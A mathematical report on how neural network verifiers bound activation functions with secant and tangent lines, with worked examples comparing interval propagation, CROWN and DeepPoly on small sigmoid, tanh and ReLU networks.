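# Secant and tangent bounds on neural network activations, and whether they converge as the partition is refined

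## What a neural network verifier computes and why it needs bounds on activations

A neural network verifier takes a trained network's weights, a region of inputs and a desired property of the outputs, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. Running the network on test inputs can't prove this, because each test covers one input and the region contains infinitely many. Engineers want such proofs where a rare wrong output could cause serious harm, as in aircraft collision avoidance or the control of robots. The proofs are hard because each neuron applies a nonlinear function, which most practical verifiers handle by bounding it above and below with simpler functions, usually straight lines.

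### Networks, regions and margins

A feedforward network computes in layers. Each layer receives a vector v of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies v by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a one-variable function s, the activation function, to every entry of the result:

v_next = s(Wv + b)

A neuron's pre-activation z is the input to its activation function. This report often refers to three activation functions. ReLU returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), increases smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh increases smoothly from −1 to 1. The last layer usually has no activation function. Without activation functions, the whole network would be a single linear map, and a verifier could find its minimum over a box just by checking the signs of its coefficients.

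The input region is nearly always a box, with a lower and upper limit on each input coordinate. For an image classifier, the box typically contains every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph's by at most some small ε. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used boxes of sensor readings for 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One box contains the situations in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying almost straight at the drone. The network scores five possible advisories and issues the one with the lowest score. The property to be verified is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score anywhere in that box.

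For a classifier the usual property is robustness: no input in the box changes the predicted class. Write m(x) for the output margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. The network prefers the correct class to that rival throughout the box B exactly when

min m(x) over all x in B > 0,

and a verifier solves one such problem for each rival. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the general form, which is to show F(x) > 0 for all x in B, where F may combine a network with other functions. One can also turn the question round, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, do, and ask whether B contains an input whose output lands in a forbidden set. A box that includes its edges is an example of a compact domain, which for regions in ordinary space means closed and bounded.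 A continuous function on a compact domain attains its minimum, so there is always an actual worst input to find.

### Why sampling falls short

A single input with a margin below zero refutes the property, but testing many inputs from the box without finding one shows very little. A handful of ReLU neurons can build a margin on [0, 1] that is positive everywhere except on an interval one millionth long, and a million random samples miss that interval with a probability of about 37 percent. Sampling is far less reliable in high dimensions. The box around a 28 by 28 greyscale image has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236, in addition to its interior.

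Samples can prove a property of the whole box if we know a limit on how fast the network's output changes between them. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest K such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K·d. If every point of the box lies within d of some sample, the margin never falls more than K·d below the smallest sampled margin. This method is hard to use because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and because K can be large. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that reconstruct images from radio signals, and bounded K by multiplying the constants of the separate layers. The bound for the largest decoder was 215.6, which special training reduced to 25.5. Even then, the bound guarantees only that a disturbance of length 0.01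 shifts the output by at most 0.255.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU network is linear wherever each neuron's input stays on one side of zero. An exact method can therefore fix every ReLU as active or inactive, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for each other combination. With n ReLU neurons there are up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for one of the ACAS Xu networks.

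Cleverer methods skip most of the cases on many problems, but probably none can do so on all of them, since the problem is NP-hard. That means it is at least as hard as every problem whose positive answers a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves such a problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Katz and colleagues argued for this by translating a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

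1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Replacing x by 1 − x handles a "not". Add up the expressions for m clauses and the sum reaches m only when every clause holds, so a verifier able to say whether the output can reach m would also solve 3-SAT.

The translation also needs a part that forces the network's inputs, which are real numbers, to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the filter used for this in the original proof lets through every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The theorem still holds with this correction, and in a stronger form, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard for some narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and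 colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, and with positive answers that can be checked quickly) for deep networks with a single input in [0, 1] and four neurons per layer. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer and remains open for two and three.

All of this concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks did not behave like encoded 3-SAT instances. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, largely because many ReLUs did not matter for the property being checked.

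Verification is harder with curved activation functions, because they can't be split into a finite list of linear cases. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for a set of activation functions that includes sigmoid and tanh, an exact method that always finishes exists only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes the positive answer as a conjecture.

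Allowing a small tolerance removes the difficulty. The verifier then only has to distinguish networks for which some output comes within δ of the forbidden set from networks for which no output comes within 2δ, and it may give either answer in between. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez et al.) proves that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, like exact verification of ReLU networks. So for curved activations, approximation with a controlled error is the only known general method, and the size of that error matters a great deal.

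### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

Isac and colleagues call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it terminates on every query. The word "sound" also applies to a single bound, so a lower bound on the margin is sound if it holds at every point of the region. Every bound must be sound, because even one unsound bound can lead the verifier to accept a false statement as proved.

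An incomplete verifier gives up completeness for speed. It computes a lower bound L on the true minimum of the margin. If L is positive, the minimum is too, which proves the property. If L is negative or zero, the verifier returns "unknown", because the true minimum might still be positive. For a network whose true minimum is 0.3, a bound of 0.1 proves the property, but a bound of −0.2 is too loose to prove it.

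Current verifiers run several methods in sequence. Li and colleagues describe this sequence for α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier. It first runs a gradient-based search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes sound bounds in one fast pass. If those bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound, which splits the region into parts and bounds each part separately. Branch and bound is complete, but it runs under a time limit, and the verifier also returns "inconclusive" if time runs out.

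### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to obtain sound bounds is to push intervals through the network. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [0, 1], and a neuron with pre-activation

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.

Because x₂ has a negative weight, z is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, which gives 0 − 3 + 1 = −2. It is largest when x₁ is largest and x₂ is smallest, which gives 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. The neuron's pre-activation interval is therefore [−2, 3]. In general, the lower bound combines positive weights with the inputs' lower limits and negative weights with their upper limits, and the upper bound does the reverse. Since the sigmoid is increasing, the neuron's output lies between σ(−2) ≈ 0.119 and σ(3) ≈ 0.953. The output intervals of each layer are the input intervals of the next, so the same calculation can be repeated through the last layer.

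For a single neuron fed directly by the box, the interval is exact. Errors begin when neurons that depend on the same inputs meet again. Give the network a second sigmoid neuron whose pre-activation is 2x₁ − 3x₂, always exactly 1 less than z, and let the output be the first neuron minus the second:

F = σ(z) − σ(z − 1).

The sigmoid is increasing, so F is always positive, and its true minimum over the box is 0.072. Interval propagation gives the second neuron the range [0.047, 0.881] and subtracts that neuron's largest value from the first neuron's smallest, which gives a lower bound of 0.119 − 0.881 = −0.762. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" even though the property is true. It has combined the first neuron's value at one corner of the box with the second neuron's value at the opposite corner, and no single input can produce both.

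In deep networks this loss often accumulates until the bounds are useless. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that suitable training can adapt a network so that its interval bounds become tight, but this doesn't help when a network must be verified without retraining. CROWN and DeepPoly, the main methods discussed below, replace the constant bounds on each neuron with lines, which capture how its output varies with its input. Both methods still need a pre-activation interval for every neuron, since a line that stays above the sigmoid on [−2, 3] may cross it outside that interval.

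### Convexity and two kinds of convergence

The way a function bends determines which lines stay on the correct side of it. A function is convex on an interval if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the segment never runs above it. An inflection point is where the graph changes from one to the other. ReLU is convex everywhere. The sigmoid and tanh each have an inflection point at zero, with the convex part to the left and the concave part to the right, so both functions are convex on part of the interval [−2, 3] and concave on the rest.

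Dividing an interval into pieces and bounding the function separately on each piece should give tighter bounds, and it does in the small network above. If we cut the range of z into six equal pieces, each runs from some a to a + 5/6. On each piece the second pre-activation is at most a − 1/6, so interval propagation gives F the lower bound σ(a) − σ(a − 1/6), which is positive. The smallest of the six bounds is 0.016, which proves the property but is well below the true minimum of 0.072.

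As the pieces keep shrinking, the bounds may converge in either of two senses. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if, at each fixed x, its values approach the limit. It converges uniformly if the largest gap over the whole domain goes to zero. The functions xⁿ on [0, 1] converge pointwise but not uniformly. Their limit is 0 at every x below 1 and 1 at x = 1, but convergence is slower the closer x is to 1. At n = 100, the value is 0.37 at x = 0.99 and 0.90 at x = 0.999. For every n, the gap can be made as close to 1 as one likes by choosing x close enough to 1. On the shorter interval [0, 0.9], the convergence is uniform because the largest gap is 0.9ⁿ, which goes to zero.

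A verifier needs the uniform kind, because it does not know in advance where the worst input lies. Suppose a lower bound L(x) never falls more than δ below F(x) anywhere in the region. Then

min F − δ ≤ min L ≤ min F,

and any property that holds with a margin larger than δ gets its proof. If the bounds converge only pointwise, the gap can stay large at some point that moves about as the partition changes, and no such inequality follows.

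Suppose we divide a neuron's pre-activation interval into pieces and give each piece its own upper and lower line. The first question is whether refining the partition closes the gap to the activation function uniformly, and whether the gap at the output of the whole network closes with it. The second, separate question is whether working verifiers refine the partition. CROWN and DeepPoly place one line above and one line below each activation function across the entire pre-activation interval, so a theorem about ever finer partitions does not by itself apply to them.

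## Secant and tangent bounds on a single interval

On one interval, a verifier can use a secant and a tangent of the activation function's graph as its two bounds. The secant joins the endpoints of the graph on that interval, and the tangent touches the graph at one point.

For a function f on [l, u], the secant is

S(z) = f(l) + (z − l) · (f(u) − f(l)) / (u − l)

and the tangent at a point t of the interval is

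T(z) = f(t) + f′(t)(z − t),

where f′(t) is the slope of f at t. If l = u, the secant formula divides by zero. The neuron's input then has only one possible value, and *Certified but Private* (2026), which builds proofs about networks that keep the network itself secret, uses the tangent there as both bounds.

### Why the lines are sound

Suppose f is convex. Every z in the interval has the form (1 − λ)l + λu for some λ between 0 and 1, and at that z the secant has height (1 − λ)f(l) + λf(u). By the definition of convexity,

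f((1 − λ)l + λu) ≤ (1 − λ)f(l) + λf(u),

which is the statement f(z) ≤ S(z).

For the tangent, apply the same inequality to t and any other point z of the interval, subtract f(t) from both sides and divide by λ:

[f(t + λ(z − t)) − f(t)] / λ ≤ f(z) − f(t).

As λ shrinks to zero, the left side tends to f′(t)(z − t). Hence f(z) ≥ f(t) + f′(t)(z − t) = T(z) for every t in the interval. So the secant is a sound upper bound on a convex function, and every tangent is a sound lower bound. If f is concave, then −f is convex and both inequalities reverse, so the secant lies below f and every tangent lies above it.

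### Contact at the breakpoints

The secant meets f at both endpoints, l and u. A tangent meets f at t and, if f is curved throughout the interval, nowhere else, so the tangent at the midpoint does not meet f at either endpoint. Some verifiers still use the midpoint tangent. For example, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds tanh on a convex interval by the secant above and the midpoint tangent below.

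A tangent bound that meets f at both endpoints, l and u, needs a tangent at each one and switches between them where they cross. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction. For the secant bound, it splits each piece at its midpoint and draws a secant on each half, so both bounds have two segments per piece.

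To find the crossing point c, set the two tangents equal:

f(l) + f′(l)(c − l) = f(u) + f′(u)(c − u)

and solve for c:

c = [f(u) − f(l) + f′(l)·l − f′(u)·u] / [f′(l) − f′(u)].

For a convex f, the tangent at u is at or below f(l) when z = l, and the tangent at l is at or below f(u) when z = u, so the two tangents cross at a point c between l and u. The tangent bound is loosest at c. To the left of c, the gap is f minus the tangent at l, which grows with z because the slope of f never falls below f′(l). To the right of c, the gap is f minus the tangent at u, which shrinks because the slope of f never exceeds f′(u). If f′(l) = f′(u), the formula for c does not apply, but f is then a straight line on the interval and needs no bounds. If f has a kink at l or u, the slope used there is the one-sided slope from inside the interval.

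On [0, 2], tanh is concave, so the secant lies below it and the tangents lie above it. Since tanh(2) = 0.964, the secant is 0.482z. The gap between tanh and the secant is largest where their slopes are equal, at 1 − tanh²z = 0.482. This gives tanh z = 0.720, z ≈ 0.91 and a gap of 0.720 − 0.437 ≈ 0.28. The tangent at 0 is z, and the tangent at 2 is 0.823 + 0.071z. They cross at c ≈ 0.89, where tanh is 0.709 and the upper bound is 0.885.

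| Bound on tanh over [0, 2] | Side | Largest gap | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secant, from 0 to 2 | below | 0.28 | z ≈ 0.91 |
| Two secants, meeting at 1 | below | 0.08 | z ≈ 0.53 |
| Tangent at 1 | above | 0.34 | z = 0 |
| Tangent at 0 | above | 1.04 | z = 2 |
| Tangents at 0 and 2 | above | 0.18 | z ≈ 0.89 |

A later section derives how fast these gaps shrink as the pieces get narrower.

### Continuity, monotonicity and range

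If f is increasing, the secant and the pair of endpoint tangents both start at f(l) and end at f(u). Neither falls in between, because the secants and tangents of an increasing function never have negative slope. Each bound therefore takes exactly the values from f(l) to f(u), the same range as f. If we divide the interval into pieces, the bounds on neighbouring pieces join up, because both equal f at the shared breakpoint. The upper and lower bounds over the whole interval are therefore continuous and increasing, even where one piece uses a secant and the next uses tangents.

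Midpoint tangents have none of these guarantees. The tangent to tanh at 1 reaches 1.18 at z = 2, although tanh never exceeds 1. With the pieces [0, 1] and [1, 2], the midpoint tangents give an upper bound that rises to 0.855 at z = 1 and then drops to 0.815 at the same point.

A bound with a jump like this is still sound, since a verifier only needs each inequality to hold at every point. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) uses piecewise bounds that jump between segments. Kofnov and colleagues do need continuity, because they turn each bound into a small ReLU network, whose output is always continuous. They also need each bound to preserve the function's range, so that the intervals computed for the next layer stay valid when the bound replaces the function.

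### ReLU and the triangle relaxation

ReLU is convex, so the secant is its upper bound. When l < 0 < u, the secant runs from (l, 0) to (u, u):

S(z) = u(z − l) / (u − l).

The tangent at l is the line 0 and the tangent at u is the line z, so the maximum of the two is ReLU itself. The region between these tangents and the secant is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), known as the triangle relaxation. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) credits it to Ehlers (2017). The vertical gap between the bounds is largest at zero, where it equals −lu/(u − l). For the pre-activation interval [−2, 3], that is 6/5 = 1.2.

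A verifier that allows only one lower line cannot represent the triangle's whole lower edge. ReLU has no single slope at zero, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 touches the graph there and stays below it, so Li and colleagues let the verifier choose α. If the interval lies on one side of zero, ReLU is linear and both bounds are exact. Splitting the interval at zero therefore removes the whole gap, whereas a smooth curved function keeps some gap on every finite partition.

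### S-shaped functions

Neither proof covers an interval on which the function is partly convex and partly concave, such as [−2, 2] for the sigmoid. The secant over this interval, 0.5 + 0.190z, crosses the sigmoid at z = 0. It is below the sigmoid at z = 1 (0.690 versus 0.731) and above it at z = −1 (0.310 versus 0.269), so it is not a sound upper or lower bound.

As one remedy, Kofnov and colleagues cut the interval at every inflection point and kink before dividing it further, so that each piece is convex or concave throughout. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper bound is then the secant on [−2, 0], followed on [0, 2] by the tangents at 0 and 2, and it exceeds the sigmoid by at most 0.041.

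A verifier that wants a single line across the whole interval can instead start at the left endpoint and find the line that is tangent to the curve further along. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the paper that introduced CROWN, define its tangent point d ≥ 0 by

(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

The left side is the slope of the secant from l to d, and the right side is the slope of the curve at d. For l = −2, the solution is d ≈ 0.917, and the line is 0.119 + 0.204(z + 2). The lower bound is the mirror image, a line through the right endpoint that is tangent to the curve at a point left of zero. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same pair of lines for a sigmoid whose interval crosses zero.

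Combining the two earlier proofs shows that the line is sound. The sigmoid is concave from zero to u, so the line, which is tangent to it at d, lies above it there. From l to zero the sigmoid is convex and lies below its secant over [l, 0]. The line meets that secant at l and is higher at zero, so it lies above the secant and hence above the sigmoid. On [−2, 2] the largest gap between the line and the sigmoid is 0.055, which occurs both at z ≈ −0.92 and at the right endpoint.

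No formula in elementary functions gives d, but it is easy to compute. Define

g(d) = σ(d) − σ(l) − σ′(d)(d − l),

which is the height of the tangent at d above the left endpoint of the graph. For positive d this quantity increases with d, so it has one zero, and Bunel and colleagues find it by binary search or by Newton's method, which repeatedly follows a tangent of g down to the axis. Because d depends only on l, a verifier can also tabulate the solutions in advance.

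Rounding the tangent point d down can make the upper bound unsound. With l = −2, the tangent at 1 passes 0.022 above the left endpoint and is a sound upper bound, but the tangent at 0.9 passes 0.004 below it and is unsound. A binary search for d should therefore return the upper end of its final bracket. Every tangent point from d to u gives a sound upper line, and a later section reports which choice works best in practice.

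If d lies beyond u, the secant over the whole interval is a sound upper bound, even though the interval contains the inflection point. This happens on [−2, 0.5], where the sigmoid's slope at the right endpoint is 0.235 and the secant's is 0.201. Bunel and colleagues prove the bound by considering the secant minus the sigmoid, which is zero at both endpoints. The slope of this difference is zero where σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) equals the secant's slope. This equation is quadratic in σ(z), so it has at most two solutions, and one of them lies at or beyond u. The difference can therefore turn only once inside the interval, so it rises and then falls back to zero without becoming negative.

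### Convex hulls

The convex hull of the graph of f is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. In *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, Carrasco and Muñoz (2024) express the hull in formulas as the region between the convex envelope (the highest convex function that stays below f) and the concave envelope (the lowest concave function that stays above f). No set of straight-line bounds that are each sound on the whole interval can describe a region smaller than the hull.

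Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022) note in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* that the convex envelope of a convex function is the function itself and the concave envelope is the secant. The concave envelope is the secant because a concave function that lies above f at l and u must lie above the segment between those points. The triangle is thus the convex hull of ReLU on an interval that crosses zero. It also follows that no lower line or combination of lower lines can reduce the gap of 0.28 under tanh at z ≈ 0.91 unless the interval [0, 2] is divided.

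For the sigmoid on an interval [l, u] that crosses zero, Bunel and colleagues show that the concave envelope follows a straight line from the sigmoid's value at l to the point d where that line is tangent to the curve, then the sigmoid itself from d to u. If d lies beyond u, the concave envelope is the secant. The convex envelope is again the mirror image. On [−2, 2], the concave envelope is straight up to 0.917 and curved beyond it, so a single linear upper bound can touch it along the straight part or at one point of the curved part.

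Solving for the tangent point takes time. Wilhelm and colleagues measured 0.90 microseconds to compute both of the sigmoid's envelopes and their slopes at one point. The same computation took 0.17 microseconds for softplus, a smooth convex relative of ReLU that needs no tangent point. They argue that the tighter bounds are worth the extra time because the rest of an optimisation run takes far longer.

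The correct envelope depends on the function's curvature, which can be misjudged at a kink. The activation function SELU equals 1.051z for positive z and 1.758(e^z − 1) for negative z. Wilhelm and colleagues list it as convex, but its slope drops from 1.758 to 1.051 at zero, and a convex function's slope never decreases. The secant over [−0.1, 0.1] passes 0.031 below SELU at zero, so it is not a sound upper bound. Carrasco and Muñoz require an S-shaped function only to be continuous, convex up to some point and concave after it. Their definition covers SELU, with the kink in place of a smooth inflection point, and they show that its concave envelope is still a secant followed by the function itself.

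### Functions that bend more than once

GELU, an activation function common in language models, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. It is concave below −√2, convex between −√2 and √2, and concave above √2. If an interval contains only one of these inflection points, the method already described for a single inflection point applies, with a reflection when the concave part comes first.

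If the interval contains both inflection points, −√2 and √2, Wilhelm and colleagues show that the concave envelope is the secant. GELU falls to the left of −√2 and rises with a slope above 1 to the right of √2, while the secant's slope is between 0 and 1, so the curve drops below the secant moving inward from either endpoint. Between the inflection points, GELU is convex, so it stays below the secant there too. The secant is a sound upper bound but can be very loose. On [−3, 3], it is 1.5 above GELU at zero. The convex envelope consists of a line from the left endpoint to a tangent point, GELU itself up to a second tangent point, and a line from there to the right endpoint.

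The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²z, is bell-shaped, with inflection points at about ±0.66. Verifiers need bounds on this slope when a property concerns how fast a network's output changes. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) derives bounding lines for such functions directly, using tangents that pass through the interval's endpoints, instead of combining looser bounds on tanh and the square.

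Sine changes curvature at every multiple of π. Within [−π, π], Li and colleagues use a secant and a tangent if the interval lies on one side of zero, and two tangents if it crosses zero. Because sine is not always increasing, bounds made from endpoint tangents can exceed its range. On [0, π], these tangents are z and π − z, which cross at a height of π/2 ≈ 1.57, while sine's maximum is 1.

Kern and colleagues avoid this case analysis by fixing a slope m and shifting the line mz upward until it clears the function. The required shift is

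b = max over z in [l, u] of f(z) − mz,

and the maximum lies either at an endpoint or at a point where f has slope m. For the sigmoid, those points have σ(z) = ½ ± √(¼ − m), so the verifier has at most four candidates to compare. The unsound secant of the sigmoid on [−2, 2] becomes a sound upper bound when raised by 0.041. For functions such as GELU, where no formula gives the points of slope m, they first enclose the function between piecewise linear bounds and compute the shift from those. Their code for a shared set of activation functions takes 154 lines, against 1,340 for the separate constructions in α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that adjusts its lines by optimisation.

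Every slope gives a sound line under this method, but many of the lines are looser than necessary. Kern and colleagues prove that a slope outside the range found along the concave envelope always gives a worse upper bound than the nearest slope in that range. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the range is 0.105 to 0.204.

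## How CROWN and DeepPoly carry one line per side through a network

Once a verifier has a line above and a line below every activation function, it must combine them into a bound on the network's output. Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced one method for this, CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced another, DeepPoly. Both methods work backwards from the output, replacing each activation function with one of its two lines until only a linear function of the network's input remains, but they choose the lines differently.

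A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare them:

y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2), for x in [0, 2].

The pre-activations are z₁ = x, with interval [0, 2], and z₂ = x/2, with interval [0, 1]. The output weights are 1 and −1. Since tanh(2) = 0.964 and tanh(1) = 0.762, interval propagation bounds y between −0.762 and 0.964. The true range is much narrower, from 0 at x = 0 to 0.300 at x ≈ 1.06.

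### Back-substitution

Suppose every neuron i already has a pre-activation interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] and two lines that satisfy

pᵢz + qᵢ ≤ s(z) ≤ Pᵢz + Qᵢ for every z in [lᵢ, uᵢ].

We want to bound F = Σ cᵢs(zᵢ) + d, a linear combination of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound F from above, we replace s(zᵢ) with its upper line where cᵢ is positive and with its lower line where cᵢ is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The result is linear in the pre-activations z. Since z = Wv + b, where v is the vector of the previous layer's outputs, we can substitute for z without loosening the bound, which makes it linear in v. Repeating these two steps gives a bound that is linear in the outputs of the layer before that.

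With c⁺ for the positive entries of c and c⁻ for the negative ones (zeros elsewhere), and ∘ for multiplication entry by entry, one layer of the calculation is

d ← d + c⁺·Q + c⁻·q
c ← c⁺∘P + c⁻∘p
d ← d + c·b
c ← cW

in that order. At the input, this leaves F(x) ≤ c·x + d for every x in the box. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, which the signs of its coefficients identify, so the final bound is

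c⁺·x_high + c⁻·x_low + d,

where x_low and x_high hold the box's lower and upper limits. For a lower bound on F, exchange the two lines in the first two updates and the two limits in the last formula. The bound is sound because every step replaces a quantity with one that is at least as large throughout the box.

In the example, take the secant as the lower line for each neuron and the tangent at the middle of its interval as the upper line. The middles are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, both of which correspond to x = 1:

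0.482z₁ ≤ tanh(z₁) ≤ 0.342 + 0.420z₁
0.762z₂ ≤ tanh(z₂) ≤ 0.069 + 0.786z₂

The upper bound on y uses the first neuron's upper line and the second neuron's lower line:

y ≤ 0.342 + 0.420x − 0.381x = 0.342 + 0.039x ≤ 0.420.

The lower bound uses the other two:

y ≥ 0.482x − 0.069 − 0.393x = −0.069 + 0.089x ≥ −0.069.

The interval [−0.069, 0.420] is less than a third as wide as the one from interval propagation. It is narrower because both neurons' lines are written in terms of the same x, so the x terms mostly cancel in the subtraction. Interval propagation discards x before subtracting, so it can't use this cancellation.

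### Where the pre-activation intervals come from

CROWN and DeepPoly need a neuron's pre-activation interval before they can draw its lines. For the first hidden layer, this interval comes directly from the input box. For each neuron in the second layer, they treat the pre-activation as the quantity F and back-substitute twice, once for each limit of the interval. They then draw the second layer's lines and repeat the process layer by layer to the output.

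Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU network that has two inputs, each in [−1, 1]. The first two neurons have pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, both in [−2, 2], and the upper line for each is 0.5z + 1. A neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs. Interval propagation bounds the sum by 2 + 2 = 4. Back-substitution gives

0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

while the true maximum is 2.

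The same network shows why the verifier should bound the margin between two outputs as one expression. DeepPoly bounds the outputs by [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], and subtracting these intervals gives a margin of at least −1, which is too weak to prove that the first output is larger. When DeepPoly back-substitutes the difference instead, a term common to both outputs cancels and the lower bound rises to 1, which proves that the first output is always larger. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same step for CROWN, where it is done by subtracting one row of the last weight matrix from another.

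Both methods take far less computation than an exact one. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's running time as O(m²n³), which means it grows at most in proportion to m²n³. Carrying the bounds for a whole layer back through one earlier layer requires multiplying two n by n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and each of the m layers needs up to m such steps. Singh and colleagues give the same growth rate for DeepPoly. They add that a verifier can save time by stopping the substitution at an intermediate layer and inserting that layer's intervals, but this loses some precision. If the verifier stops before the first substitution, the method reduces to interval propagation.

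### CROWN's lines

For sigmoid and tanh, Zhang and colleagues classify intervals by the signs of l and u. If the function is convex or concave on the whole interval, CROWN uses the secant as the bound on one side and any tangent on the other. In one sentence, the paper mistakenly describes the function as concave in both cases, but its tables give the correct lines.

On an interval that crosses the inflection point, CROWN uses the two tangents described in the previous section, each passing through an endpoint, and finds them by binary search. If a tangent point falls outside the interval, CROWN uses the secant instead.

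The rule does not specify the tangent point when the interval lies on one side of zero. *Certified but Private* uses the midpoint in its restatement of CROWN. When the tangent is the upper line, no other sound upper line leaves a smaller area between itself and the curve. This is because the area under a line over [l, u] is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint. Every sound upper line must be at least as high as the curve there, and the midpoint tangent is exactly as high.

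For ReLU on an interval that crosses zero, CROWN sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which again minimises the area between the two lines. On [−2, 3], that area is 7.5 with α = 0 and 5 with α = 1, so CROWN uses α = 1. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the secant. Zhang and colleagues describe Fast-Lin as a special case of CROWN and attribute most of CROWN's gain over it to being able to choose a different slope for each neuron.

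CROWN also has a version that uses parabolas in place of lines. This leaves a quadratic function to maximise, which is hard in general, so CROWN uses a parabola only where its curvature makes that function concave, and a straight line elsewhere.

### DeepPoly's lines

DeepPoly needs no search. For sigmoid and tanh it computes two slopes,

λ = (s(u) − s(l)) / (u − l) and λ′ = min(s′(l), s′(u)),

the slope of the secant and the smaller of the two endpoint slopes. The lower line always passes through the left endpoint of the graph and the upper line through the right endpoint. A line has slope λ, which makes it the secant, if the function's curvature on the whole interval makes the secant sound on that side. Otherwise it has slope λ′.

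The slope of an S-shaped function rises up to the inflection point and falls after it, so its minimum on any interval is at an endpoint. The curve is therefore at least as steep as λ′ everywhere on [l, u]. A line of slope λ′ that meets the curve at l stays on or below it across the interval, and one that meets the curve at u stays on or above it. Both lines are sound bounds, even when the interval crosses the inflection point.

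| Interval | Side | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex part, u ≤ 0 | above | secant | secant |
| | below | tangent at any point of [l, u] | tangent at l |
| Concave part, l ≥ 0 | above | tangent at any point of [l, u] | tangent at u |
| | below | secant | secant |
| Across the inflection, l < 0 < u | above | tangent through the left endpoint, or secant | slope λ′ through the right endpoint |
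| | below | tangent through the right endpoint, or secant | slope λ′ through the left endpoint |

On an interval in the convex or concave part, DeepPoly's line of slope λ′ is a tangent, because the smaller endpoint slope is the slope at the endpoint it passes through. When the interval crosses the inflection at zero, both lines have slope λ′. If u > |l|, this is the slope at u, so the upper line is the tangent there. The lower line passes through the left endpoint with the same slope, but it is not a tangent, because the curve has that slope only at u on this interval. If |l| > u, the lower line is a tangent and the upper line is not. Both lines are tangents only when the interval is symmetric about zero.

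This simplicity leaves a wide band between the lines. On [−1, 2], the sigmoid's endpoint slopes are 0.197 and 0.105, so both of DeepPoly's lines have the smaller slope, 0.105, and stay 0.297 apart vertically. CROWN's two lines almost meet at the left endpoint and are 0.095 apart at the right one.

DeepPoly also loses precision in the worked example. Its upper lines are the tangents at the right endpoints, 0.823 + 0.071z₁ and 0.342 + 0.420z₂, and its lower lines are secants. These lines bound y by [−0.342, 0.823]. Both limits occur at x = 0, the point furthest from where the tangents touch.

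The DeepPoly paper is inconsistent about intervals that start at exactly zero, as both intervals in this example do. Its definition uses the secant as the lower line only if l > 0, but its soundness proof uses it if l ≥ 0. Under the printed definition, the lower lines have slope λ′ instead, and the bounds on y widen to [−0.620, 0.823]. Both versions are sound, so an implementer should follow the proof, which gives tighter bounds here.

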